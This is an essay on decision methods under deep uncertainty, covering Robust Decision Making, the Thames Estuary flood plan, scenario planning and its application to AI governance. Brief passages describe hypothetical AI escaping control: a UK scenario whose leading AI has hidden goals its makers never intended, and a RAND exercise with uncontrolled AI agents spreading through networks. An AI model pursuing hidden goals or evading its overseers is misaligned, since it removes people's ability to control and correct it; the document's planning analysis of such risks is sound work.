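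Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the computer's job as stress-testing strategies against a great many plausible futures, so that people make better decisions even though their predictions get no better. The procedure has four steps:

1. Analysts and decision-makers frame the problem. They list the options they control, the uncertainties they don't control, and the measures by which they will judge success. They also need a model that calculates the measures from the options and the uncertainties.
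2. The computer runs each option through many futures. A future here is one combination of values for the uncertain quantities, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. Everyone compares what the options cost and what they protect against, then revises the options and repeats the test.

According to VerdeXchange's *RAND Releases Report*, RAND had tried the method on subjects as different as education and terrorism insurance. A water agency in southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, later became one of the method's standard examples. The agency served about 800,000 people and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. More than half its water came from the ground and about a third from elsewhere in the state. In 2005 it had adopted a long-range plan that relied heavily on groundwater and recycling.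 Its planners had used an ordinary probability analysis and aimed to keep the chance of a shortage over the next 25 years below 7%.

David Groves, Robert Lempert and two RAND colleagues then examined the plan with the agency's staff in four workshops, according to Uncertain Futures, a website on planning methods. They built a month-by-month model of the region's water supply and demand from 2005 to 2040, and checked it against the climate of 1980 to 2003. They varied eight assumptions about the climate and the agency's own plans, which gave 200 simulations, and tested nine management strategies. For each simulation they added the cost of supplying water to the cost of any shortages, both in present-day money. They counted a strategy as failing if the total was above a threshold.

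The agency's plan was vulnerable in two opposite ways. People ran out of water in futures where the climate became drier, rain came in short bursts and recycling fell short. In wetter futures where recycling worked well, the agency paid for supplies that nobody needed. A planner who checked only the chance of a shortage would have counted these wetter futures as successes.

The team also compared acting at once with waiting to see how conditions developed. Most alternative strategies were less vulnerable to bad futures than the original plan. Some included updates, which were measures the agency would adopt later only if they proved necessary. As with the staged project, keeping the option open costs something but avoids the largest mistakes.

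Two hundred simulations are too few to cover every combination of eight assumptions, even if each can take only a high or a low value, which gives 256 combinations. Three values each give 6,561. Later studies were larger. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* reports that the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California ran its main planning model over many thousands of cases to find out what to monitor during a 25-year plan.

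### Describing the futures in which a plan fails

Thousands of results are no use to a manager unless someone can describe the bad ones. Scenario discovery is the step that does this. A computer searches for a simple set of conditions, such as "rainfall down by more than 10% and recycling below target", that picks out most of the failures and few of the successes. Analysts call such a set of conditions a box. (They also call it a scenario, though it has little in common with scenarios written as narratives.)

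Analysts judge the box by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of cases inside the box that are failures. They need both measures because a box containing every simulation would have perfect coverage but wouldn't separate failures from successes, while a box around a single failure would have perfect density but miss all the others.

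The usual search method starts with every case in the box and repeatedly cuts off the thin slice at one edge whose removal raises the density most. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, the guide to a widely used program, works through an example with 882 simulations, of which 89 are of interest. Before any cuts, the density is 89/882, or about 10%. The program removes about a tenth of the remaining cases each time, so it needs around 28 cuts to reach a box of 45. All 45 are of interest, so the density is 100%, but the coverage is only 45/89, or 51%.

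This box also needs conditions on six different quantities, which few managers would remember. An analyst might prefer to stop earlier, with a larger box that might need only two or three conditions. If that box held 120 cases and 72 were of interest, its coverage would be 81% and its density 60%. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide for energy modelers, gives an easier example, where a range of gas prices and a range of solar costs together capture 85% of the cases of interest. There is no formula for how much coverage to give up for a box people can understand. Researchers also worry that a second set of simulations may produce a different box, which would mean the first one described an accident of sampling.

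Scenario discovery is the most useful part of RDM for a forecaster, because it helps her decide what to forecast. Before the analysis, the water agency might have asked her to predict southern California's climate. Afterwards, it could ask whether the region would become drier while recycling fell short.

### Walls with movable dates

Planners can also prepare for surprises by deciding in advance how a plan will change. An adaptive pathway is a sequence of measures, each used until conditions exceed what it can handle and planners switch to another. They need signposts, which are observations chosen in advance to show which future is arriving and when the plan should change. A trigger is the signpost value at which they have agreed to act.

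London's flood defences are the best-known example. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river, protects the centre of the city against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year. In 2012 the government approved a plan to manage the flood risk to the end of the century. The plan assumes the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100, but planners can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a summary by the Environment Agency, which is in charge of the plan.

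The original plan set four deadlines: higher walls downstream of the Barrier by 2040, higher walls upstream by 2065, a better Barrier and more work downstream by 2070, and more work upstream by 2100. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), reviews change the dates but not the heights. This is because the engineers know how high a wall has to be for a given sea level but are less sure when the sea will reach that level.

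The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls, the number of people living behind them, and how often the Barrier closes. More than 50 closures a year on average would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let the Barrier stay open on more high tides. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

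The first full review found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. Even at the faster rate it would rise by about 29 centimetres from 2020 to 2100, so the plan, which allowed for 90 centimetres, already assumed a great deal of acceleration. New national projections had also appeared since 2012, and the Environment Agency used the highest of them. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050. The Barrier's replacement or upgrade still has to be working by 2070, but the agency must choose it by 2040 rather than 2050, which leaves 30 years for design and construction instead of 20.

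The 2012 plan had favoured upgrading the present Barrier or building another at Long Reach. In the review, new estimates of the options' costs and benefits were much closer together, so the agency kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier further downstream, and will reassess them by 2030. If it had committed to one option in 2012, it could not have used what it learned in the next decade.

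A good trigger depends on how long it takes to respond. Suppose a wall must be higher by the time the sea has risen another 30 centimetres, and planning and building take 15 years. If the sea rises by 3.6 millimetres a year, it will rise 5.4 centimetres during the work, so the agency can wait until it has risen 24.6 centimetres. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres during the work, so the agency has to begin when it has risen 15 centimetres. A trigger of 20 centimetres would be early enough at the slower rate but five years too late at the faster one.

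In 2023 the agency raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream walls from five years to between ten and fifteen. Underestimating this planning time is as dangerous as underestimating sea level rise.

The Environment Agency has kept up its reviews. It promised the updated plan for 2022 and published it in April 2023, then added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026. A delay of some months does little harm when the sea rises by a few millimetres a year.

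### When nobody obeys the trigger

Once a signpost reaches its trigger, someone has to take the planned action, which by then may require a large sacrifice. Anthropic, a leading AI company, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported that month in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

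Changing a plan is not always a failure to follow it. The Environment Agency moved its dates because of evidence about the river and the defences. Anthropic, however, changed what it would do on reaching the trigger, and the change concerned its competitors' position rather than the danger itself. A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company pauses and a careless one overtakes it, the pause may make everyone less safe. But the exception applies in a close race, when companies are also under the most pressure to cut corners.

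Whether an adaptive plan is better than a cautious one depends on how likely people are to obey its trigger. Suppose a company can either make a system safe from the start at a cost of 10, or go ahead and promise to stop if a warning sign appears. The sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and carrying on after it would cause a loss of 100. If stopping is free and the company keeps its promise with probability h, the expected loss is 0.2 × (1 − h) × 100, or 20 × (1 − h). This is less than 10 only if h is above 50%. If stopping is expensive, h has to be higher, but the company is probably less likely to keep its promise.

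Unlike London when it spends money on flood walls, AI companies and governments have rivals who could profit if they stop. A trigger for them will therefore be more reliable if someone else enforces it, or if all the rivals have agreed to stop at the same point. Planners who assume that companies and governments will act on a trigger should at least test the plan against futures in which they ignore it.

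### Probabilities that come in unnoticed

Critics of these methods object that anyone who picks a set of futures has already made a judgement about probability. The three-project table, for example, covers only two futures. Suppose the group adds a third, in which the transition comes before the staged project reaches its halfway point, so that project yields nothing while the quick one still yields 60. The staged project's largest regret rises from 15 to 60, and the group would now choose the quick project under the rule. The group may exclude this future as too implausible, but that is a judgement about probability, and it changes which project the group chooses.

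Counting failures has the same problem. Suppose one plan fails in 30% of dry futures and no wet ones, while another fails in 5% of dry futures and 20% of wet ones. If analysts simulate 100 dry and 100 wet futures, the first plan fails 30 times and the second 25 times. If they simulate 60 dry and 140 wet, the first fails 18 times and the second 31. Which plan looks more robust depends on the mix of futures simulated, even though nobody has said how likely a dry future is.

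The objection is correct, and these methods do not avoid probabilities altogether. The problem is less serious if analysts leave probabilities to the end. They can use the simulations to find the conditions in which a plan fails, then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision. For example, if protecting a city costs 30 and would prevent a loss of 200 in a drought, the protection is worth buying if the chance of that drought is above 15%. Officials who could never have agreed on a probability may well agree on whether it is above or below 15%. The same step helps with the overly early transition that changed the result in the three-project table. The group can ask how likely that transition would have to be to justify the quick project, given what it believes about the other two futures.

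In that table, the useful range for e ran from 25% to 62.5%. Expected value can therefore be useful without exact probabilities, although some enthusiasts for these methods conclude otherwise. The probabilities need only be precise enough to separate the options.

If a safety measure is worthwhile only when the risk of catastrophe is above 1%, the worried experts will support it and the sceptics will oppose it, and more simulation won't change that. Both groups could still agree on a cheaper measure. The sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, should accept one that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent. A search for robust options can find such measures, but it can't show that they are sufficient.

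### When the model stops working

A more serious objection is that the computer can vary the rainfall, the population and the price of water, but it uses the same equations each time. If a transition changes the relationships those equations describe, all the simulated futures may be wrong.

The rule 4x(1 − x) posed the same problem, since no number of runs with the 4 fixed would have shown what happens when it becomes 3.2. An analyst could have found out by varying the 4 too, but only if she had thought it might change.

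RAND's definition includes disagreement about the model, and analysts can run several models side by side. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) says he thinks some transformation of society is inevitable after 75 years of extraordinary growth, and asks how experts can help when both they and the people they advise are sure to be surprised. He recommends using many models, learning as events unfold, and working out solutions with the people affected. The computer, which RAND calls a "prosthesis for the imagination", may also help people notice combinations that none of them had considered.

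These replies deal with part of the objection. A computer can combine known factors in ways nobody thought of, but it leaves out any factor nobody put in, as does Porter's grid of questions about the singularity. Using several models helps if at least one still works after the transition, but the analysts may not know which one until they need it.

Adaptive plans offer better protection, because a planner can notice that something has gone wrong without knowing the cause. An agency that monitors the water level will see it rise even if its theory of the climate is wrong. This works when the harm shows up in something people already measure and there is still time to act. Planners who set signposts only for the dangers they foresaw could miss a different one, and a sudden change might destroy the institution responsible for monitoring.

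The methods have spread furthest where the models are relatively good. Over 25 years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has increasingly used their ideas to include important but uncertain scientific findings (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC*). Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that relying on predictions for such decisions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. But climate planners can rely on physics. They do not know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, but they know that water will run downhill and that ice will melt when it gets warm enough. Nobody has equally reliable equations for a society in which machines do most of the thinking.

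### Proposals for AI governance

Several people have nevertheless proposed using these methods for AI. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces them to AI governance researchers. A companion post, *Rebooting AI Governance*, argues that they suit AI governance partly because it involves people and technology that affect each other. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, by Jackson (2026) at RAND, makes a broader case for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

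The most detailed proposal is *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its writer knew of nobody who was doing this for AI governance, and suggested building a model that think tanks could adapt to their own work. The model would generate tens of thousands of futures, show where a policy fails, and help each think tank prepare its response. The writer recalls that the founding of OpenAI badly surprised people who had been debating how to keep an AI system safely confined, because they had not expected a company that, as they understood it, would not try to confine one.

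The post explains the idea with the board game Othello. If a player plans a whole game around her opponent's most likely moves, her plan stops being useful as soon as he plays something else. She would do better to test general strategies over a few billion simulated games. She might find that taking as many pieces as possible works terribly, while keeping many moves available works fairly well until the endgame. She can then adopt the second strategy and work on what to do when the endgame approaches.

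The Othello example illustrates the method well, but it also shows why AI governance is harder. The rules of Othello are fixed and known, and a computer can tell who won. The proposal gives no way to discover the corresponding rules for governments and AI companies, and people would disagree about which outcomes count as winning. A model built before OpenAI existed would have included a company like it only if somebody had imagined one. The writer is therefore too optimistic in expecting no major obstacle to applying the method to a new field, since it was tested in fields with much better models.

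The post's own example suggests that the method might work for things whose behavior people understand, such as chips, ships and factories. China might blockade Taiwan to stop exports of chips, blockade it to cut off supplies to the factories, or invade to seize them. The post lists four things that could then happen to the factories, from deliberate demolition to capture intact, which makes 12 combinations. Ten further yes-or-no questions, such as whether the United States has stockpiled chips, would raise the total to 12,288. Nobody could write a plan for each, but a computer could find which stockpiles and alternative factories help in most of them. The answers could be useful to a government well before any transition, but the same model could predict very little about what more capable AI systems would do with the chips.

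Signposts are another difficulty acknowledged in the proposal. Governments and companies keep their most important plans secret, so a signpost may become visible only when it is time to act. AI may also advance too fast for the institutions that have to respond. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a law takes two years to pass, the ability will double six times in that period, so legislators would have to start when it is at 1/64 of the dangerous level. If it doubled once a year, they could wait until it reached a quarter of that level. At 1/64, there may be nothing alarming to show anyone, and many abilities that get that far will never become dangerous. Governments would gain more time by passing the law in advance, with the trigger written into it, than by measuring the ability more accurately.

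The writer also warns that if several think tanks adapt the same model, they may all fail in the same way. They now make different mistakes, so when one is unprepared, another may be ready. Suppose each of five think tanks has an independent 30% chance of being unprepared for some shock. The chance that all five are unprepared is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a shared model cut each one's risk to 10% but made them all fail together, that chance would rise to 10%. The writer thinks the benefits outweigh this danger and that think tanks could coordinate to reduce it. They would do better to build at least two models independently and to leave some people out of the exercise.

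## Scenario planning

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, and its writers don't claim it is the most likely. Scenario planners write a handful of scenarios and ask a decision-maker, such as a minister, what she would do in each. They write only a handful because a person can keep only a few futures in mind, although a computer can test a plan against thousands.

"There is a 30% chance that AI will do most junior accountants' work by 2030" is a forecast, and someone can score it in 2031. A scenario might describe a 2030 in which AI does that work and the accountants' union is campaigning for a tax on software. Nobody can score the scenario, because it gives no probability. It can still be bad, for instance if it contradicts itself or leads an accountancy college to prepare for the wrong things.

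### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario planning began as a response to a transition. Generals had always learned from earlier wars, but nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recounts how RAND first tried to solve the problem by calculation. Its first model of nuclear strategy left out so many important variables that it favoured a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers with no bombs. The United States didn't have enough fissile material to arm them, so their only purpose would have been to overwhelm Soviet air defences, regardless of what happened to the pilots.

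Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, suggested that officials study imagined wars because they had no real case histories to study. He called these invented cases "ersatz experience". An official who had worked through an accidental missile launch on paper would not be thinking about it for the first time if one happened, but she could not learn from Kahn's stories how likely a launch was.

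Companies later took up the method, most famously the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work on scenarios in the early 1970s. According to Wack's account, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, his team's first scenarios mostly combined uncertainties that managers already knew about, and didn't help anyone make decisions. The planners then looked at what each oil-exporting country stood to gain. Some, such as Saudi Arabia, had huge reserves and few people, and would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so it made sense for them to pump less and charge more. In 1972 the planners warned Shell's directors that cheap and plentiful oil was about to end, probably by 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the oil companies. This account is more modest than the popular version, in which the planners predicted the oil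 crisis of 1973.

Shell's planners didn't foresee the war of October 1973 or the Arab oil embargo that came with it. Wack thought that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the planners' warning before the crisis.

The useful part of Wack's work was close to a forecast, although admirers describe the work as a triumph of imagination over forecasting. His team argued that the comfortable future most managers expected would take several miracles, which amounts to giving it a very low probability. They based this on the exporters' incentives, a mechanism they had good reason to trust. People writing about a world run by machines have no such mechanism.

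### Building a set of scenarios

A full scenario-planning project takes three or four months, including two workshops, according to RANE's *Scenario planning and strategic forecasting* (2015). It starts with the decision the scenarios are meant to inform. For example, a company deciding whether to build a factory outside São Paulo needs scenarios relevant to that choice.

Suppose a law school is deciding whether to put up a building that it would use for thirty years. Its planners list the driving forces, which are things outside their control that could affect the decision, such as the number of 18-year-olds, the terms of student loans, how much legal work AI can do, and the rules about who may practise law. They sort the list by importance and uncertainty. The number of 18-year-olds is important but fairly predictable for the next 15 years or so, because those people have already been born,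 so the planners use the same figures in every scenario. They call the forces that are both important and uncertain the critical uncertainties.

The school chooses two of these: whether AI can do most of a junior lawyer's work, and whether the law still requires a human to sign it. Each can go either way, so there are four combinations, and the planners write a story explaining how each came about. In one, AI drafts nearly everything but a human has to sign. Law firms stop hiring juniors, and fifteen years later they are short of people with enough experience to sign. The school may not have thought of this shortage before, and it suggests a new kind of course.

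Finally, the planners test their options against each scenario. They might find that a new building pays off only if firms still hire many juniors, while renting extra rooms is acceptable in all four scenarios, which makes renting the robust choice.

Scenarios built on two uncertainties leave out a great deal, but each additional uncertainty doubles the number of combinations. Planners who want to include more uncertainties often use morphological analysis, in which they compare the possible outcomes in pairs and discard any combination containing two that could not occur together.

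### The British government's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) uses this approach and is meant to serve every department. It updates a set of scenarios that the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The extremes of five critical uncertainties gave 32 combinations. Discarding the implausible ones left 13, and the experts voted for the final five.

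The new set has six critical uncertainties. Capability is how good AI becomes. Distribution is how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use what they build. Security covers whether AI systems stay under control and how far criminals exploit them. The other three are how widely people adopt AI, how many workers it displaces, and how well countries cooperate. The office scores each from 1 to 5, with 1 and 5 as the plausible extremes for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

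| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the two scenarios with a capability of 1, progress slows after 2028. It slows in Slow Burn because computing power and good data are in short supply and present designs have limits, and in Open Frontier because a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. AI writes nearly all code in both scenarios, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work. At a capability of 3, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can finish jobs that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. At 5, AI has automated AI research, and from 2029 the leading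 systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Pairs of scenarios with equally capable AI are the most useful part of the design. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are one such pair, but unemployment is stable in the first and at recession levels in the second. In Augmented Growth, custom, law and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks, while in Transformation Economy most firms automate whatever roles they can. A minister who cannot influence the speed of AI progress can compare the two to see what she might influence instead.

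She can't make that comparison for Take-Off, the only scenario rated 5 for capability. In it, the leading AI system has hidden goals that its makers never intended, and countries are in an arms race. If her policy fails there, she can't tell whether the cause is the AI's ability, its hidden goals or the race. A sixth scenario with equally capable but secure AI would have helped to separate these causes. The office can't cover every combination, since six scales with five points each allow 15,625, but only one of its five scenarios covers the transition.

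The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In stress testing, they try a policy in all five scenarios, see where it fails and adapt it. In the third, they consider shocks: a policy fails that everyone expected to work, a trend stops, or something unexpected happens, such as worldwide support for common safety standards. The scenarios leave out British government action so that officials can add their own policies.

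Britain's health department has adapted the set of scenarios. It assumed high capability, used only the three faster scenarios, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI experts to check whether its versions were credible. That is a sensible way to look for the dangers of advanced AI, but it leaves out the danger that hospitals reorganise around systems that then stop improving. The department could have used Slow Burn to test for that.

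The department had in effect decided that slow progress was too unlikely or too harmless to plan for. The office declines to estimate how likely the scenarios are, and claims that more data and calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because data from 2028 will show whether progress has slowed. The office also makes a few probability judgments of its own. For example, one of its main findings is that a few companies will probably still dominate frontier AI towards 2030, which implies that the Open Frontier scenario is unlikely.

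### A larger set, a single story and a game

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, completed a larger set in April 2025. Its researchers cut 25 factors down to nine that seemed reasonably independent and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations of answers. One question is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast.

The researchers then removed combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not otherwise make AI a security priority. That rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. It is debatable, because governments might well start racing when they expect automated research but don't yet have it. The researchers grouped the remaining combinations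 into about ten stories, with names like "A Bright Winter" and "Silicon Blackmail", and wrote each one year by year. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. In the first version, the arms race led to acute conflict, but after some of the comments the researchers added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long stand-off.

They also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did this because misuse seemed more relevant to policy, not because they thought such futures were unlikely. Their choice is reasonable for a planning tool, but it means readers can't treat the share of stories that contain a disaster as the chance of one.

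AI 2027 follows one course of events in much more detail and splits only near the end, into one ending where the race continues and another where the leading company slows down. Its writers, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, rather than starting with a grid of uncertainties. They also made separate estimates of factors such as chip supply. The result is closer to a forecast than the other sets of scenarios. When they published it, they considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the transition, although their median dates were later.

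In a game, the players decide part of what happens. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which 10 to 16 people play senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits the country and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's computer networks. The researchers chose this format because they expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises.

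The players favoured different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of these were incompatible. They wanted a quick way to identify the attacker, backups for systems such as communications, and a plan written in advance, which they believed the United States lacked. The emphasis on identifying the attacker is partly a product of the game, since the designers had hidden the attacker's identity. The apparent lack of a plan is more informative, because a government can check whether it has one.

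RAND has run hundreds of such simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each crisis also serves as a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that produced proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning.

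Repeating a scenario game many times can provide less evidence than the number of games suggests. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of "Intelligence Rising" over four years, and conclude that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. All 43 groups played in a world the designers had imagined, so if the rules make racing more dangerous than it really is, playing more games won't correct the error.

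The written scenarios are not independent either. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used AI 2027's estimates of computing power as an upper limit. Two of the centre's other advisers later helped the Government Office for Science. All three sets of scenarios include a future in which automated AI research leads to very rapid progress, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three groups had worked separately.

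### Where the stories stop

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* looks only 36 months ahead, the shortest horizon of these outlooks apart from the games. The institute argues that beyond this, AI progress, investment and the response of institutions affect one another in ways that nobody can disentangle, so longer projections are of little use for decisions. It offers three projections of the speed of AI progress rather than full scenarios, and assigns probabilities of 5% to a plateau, 50% to progress at the recent pace and 45% to acceleration.

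These probabilities simplify the institute's advice, which separates 19 measures that would help under all three projections from 12 that prepare for the faster two. The distinction hardly matters for a measure that is useless in a plateau but equally good in the other two cases. If a plateau has only a 5% chance, such a measure is worth taking when its benefit in those two cases is at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times its cost.

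The 36-month limit suits a company planning next year's training budget, but not every decision the institute discusses. The institute points out that a data centre takes two to four years to build, so one that a government approves now may operate almost entirely after the outlook ends. The law school's building would last thirty years, well past the 36 months, however uncertain that later period is.

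The other outlooks stop soon after the transition, if they reach it at all. The British scenarios describe 2030 and add a few paragraphs about 2040, with a warning that these are much more uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations takes its loss-of-control story to 2032. AI 2027 covers only a few years after AI overtakes people. Writers can base the period before the transition on companies, laws and rivalries they know, but for the period after it they face Vinge's problem of writing a character smarter than the author. The 2040 outlook for Take-Off says growth could be unprecedented and AI could cause devastating harm, which is probably as specific as anyone can be.

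Planners can still test a long-lived decision against a very rough picture of the later world. To see the risk in a thirty-year building, the law school only has to suppose that by 2045 nobody pays human lawyers. It doesn't need to know who governs the country or what the former lawyers do instead. Planners should look as far ahead as the decision will last, and their scenarios can be less detailed for later years.

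### Why a detailed story seems likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every future that fits the detailed story also fits the simpler one. People often judge the detailed story to be more likely anyway, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of someone who thinks a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

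Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and typically answered 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations, and typically answered 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

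If a vivid scenario contains 20 developments, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A reader who finds each step convincing may think the whole scenario is far more likely. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) therefore advises security planners to avoid single scenarios and overly evocative ones.

This criticism overlooks that detail can expose gaps in a plan. Someone who writes a scenario in which governments step in before AI becomes dangerous must decide which official learns of the danger, who tells her, in which month, and what law allows her to act. If the writer can't find believable answers, he has found a problem that the general claim left out. Outsiders can also check details. If a company in the scenario trains a system a thousand times larger than today's, the writer must say where it gets the chips and electricity,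 and an engineer can tell him if he is wrong.

This defence is sound, but it mostly applies to people who write a story or analyse it closely. Readers who remember only the ending get the false confidence without the benefit. A second, equally detailed story with a different outcome helps, and AI 2027 partly provides this with its two endings. But both endings follow the same events up to the split, so comparing them teaches a reader nothing about what happens if progress is slow.

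### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Breaking a possibility into parts usually makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, and the separate estimates added up to 53%. More than 90% of deaths had natural causes, so listing the causes separately improved the estimate for natural causes and worsened the one for unnatural causes.

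Tetlock found the same effect in people who study politics. For his 2005 book, he had specialists and well-read non-specialists imagine in detail how Canada's future might unfold, including ways in which Quebec might secede. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of the outcomes, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The exercise most harmed the judgment of "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas and who had otherwise been the better forecasters, because they could see how almost any story might come true. Organisers can scale everyone's answers down to total 100%, but the best-written story will still have an advantage.

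Other experiments have been more favourable. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar who had worked with Shell's planners, asked business students for ranges that they were confident would contain some uncertain quantity. In results he published in 1993, working with scenarios tended to widen those ranges. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. For example, a manager's 90% ranges might contain the right answer only half the time. But a wider range isn't more accurate in itself, and one wide enough to include every possible answer is uninformative.

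Tetlock's and Schoemaker's results are consistent. Imagining an extreme outcome in detail makes it seem more plausible, which helps people who had dismissed it and harms people who were already taking it seriously. Schoemaker recognised this, and argued that scenarios use one bias, the appeal of a good story, to counter another, overconfidence. A planner should therefore choose scenarios according to what her audience already believes. A board that is certain AI will change nothing could benefit from reading Take-Off, while people who already think about a take-off every day might do better with Slow Burn.

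Neither experiment shows whether people then make better decisions. The best evidence on that comes from three field experiments in which Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport experts to judge long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. After using a single scenario, experts thought better or worse of an investment depending on how well it suited that scenario. Using several scenarios didn't change their confidence overall, but it made them prefer more flexible options. The experiments didn't test whether the flexibility was worth its cost, because that would have taken decades.

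Scoblic and Tetlock say forecasters complain that there is no consistent evidence for the benefits that scenario planners claim. The complaint is fair, although the evidence could hardly be consistent when the methods differ so much. A review cited by the Centre for Future Generations found that people who use such methods to govern technology have no standard framework. A two-hour crisis game and a four-month corporate project probably affect people differently, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

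### Questions that someone can score

Scoblic and Tetlock argue that scenarios and forecasts have opposite weaknesses. In 2020, for instance, RAND described four possible Chinas for 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. That range is so wide that a policymaker still doesn't know what to prepare for. A forecaster can narrow the possibilities, but only for questions so exact that a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they mean, which rules out questions like "Will China threaten American interests?"

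They propose attaching to each scenario a cluster of exact, short-term questions whose answers would help show whether that future is arriving. For the triumphant China scenario, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. Unlike an ordinary signpost, each question has a probability that forecasters can update before anything has happened.

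Suppose a government gives the triumphant China scenario a 25% chance. It thinks China has a 28% chance of taking the island if it is on the way to triumph and a 4% chance if it isn't, which makes 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 10% overall. If China takes the island, the chance of triumph rises to 0.07/0.10 = 70%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.18/0.90 = 20%. Now suppose forecasters raise the probability of a takeover from 10% to 20%. If the government keeps its other assumptions, its new estimate of the chance of triumph is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. This is only slightly higher than 25%, but the government gets the new estimate while it still has time to act.

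China did not take the island, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Neither result is very informative, because few people had expected anything else. A question, like any other indicator, is of little use if its answer is nearly certain in advance.

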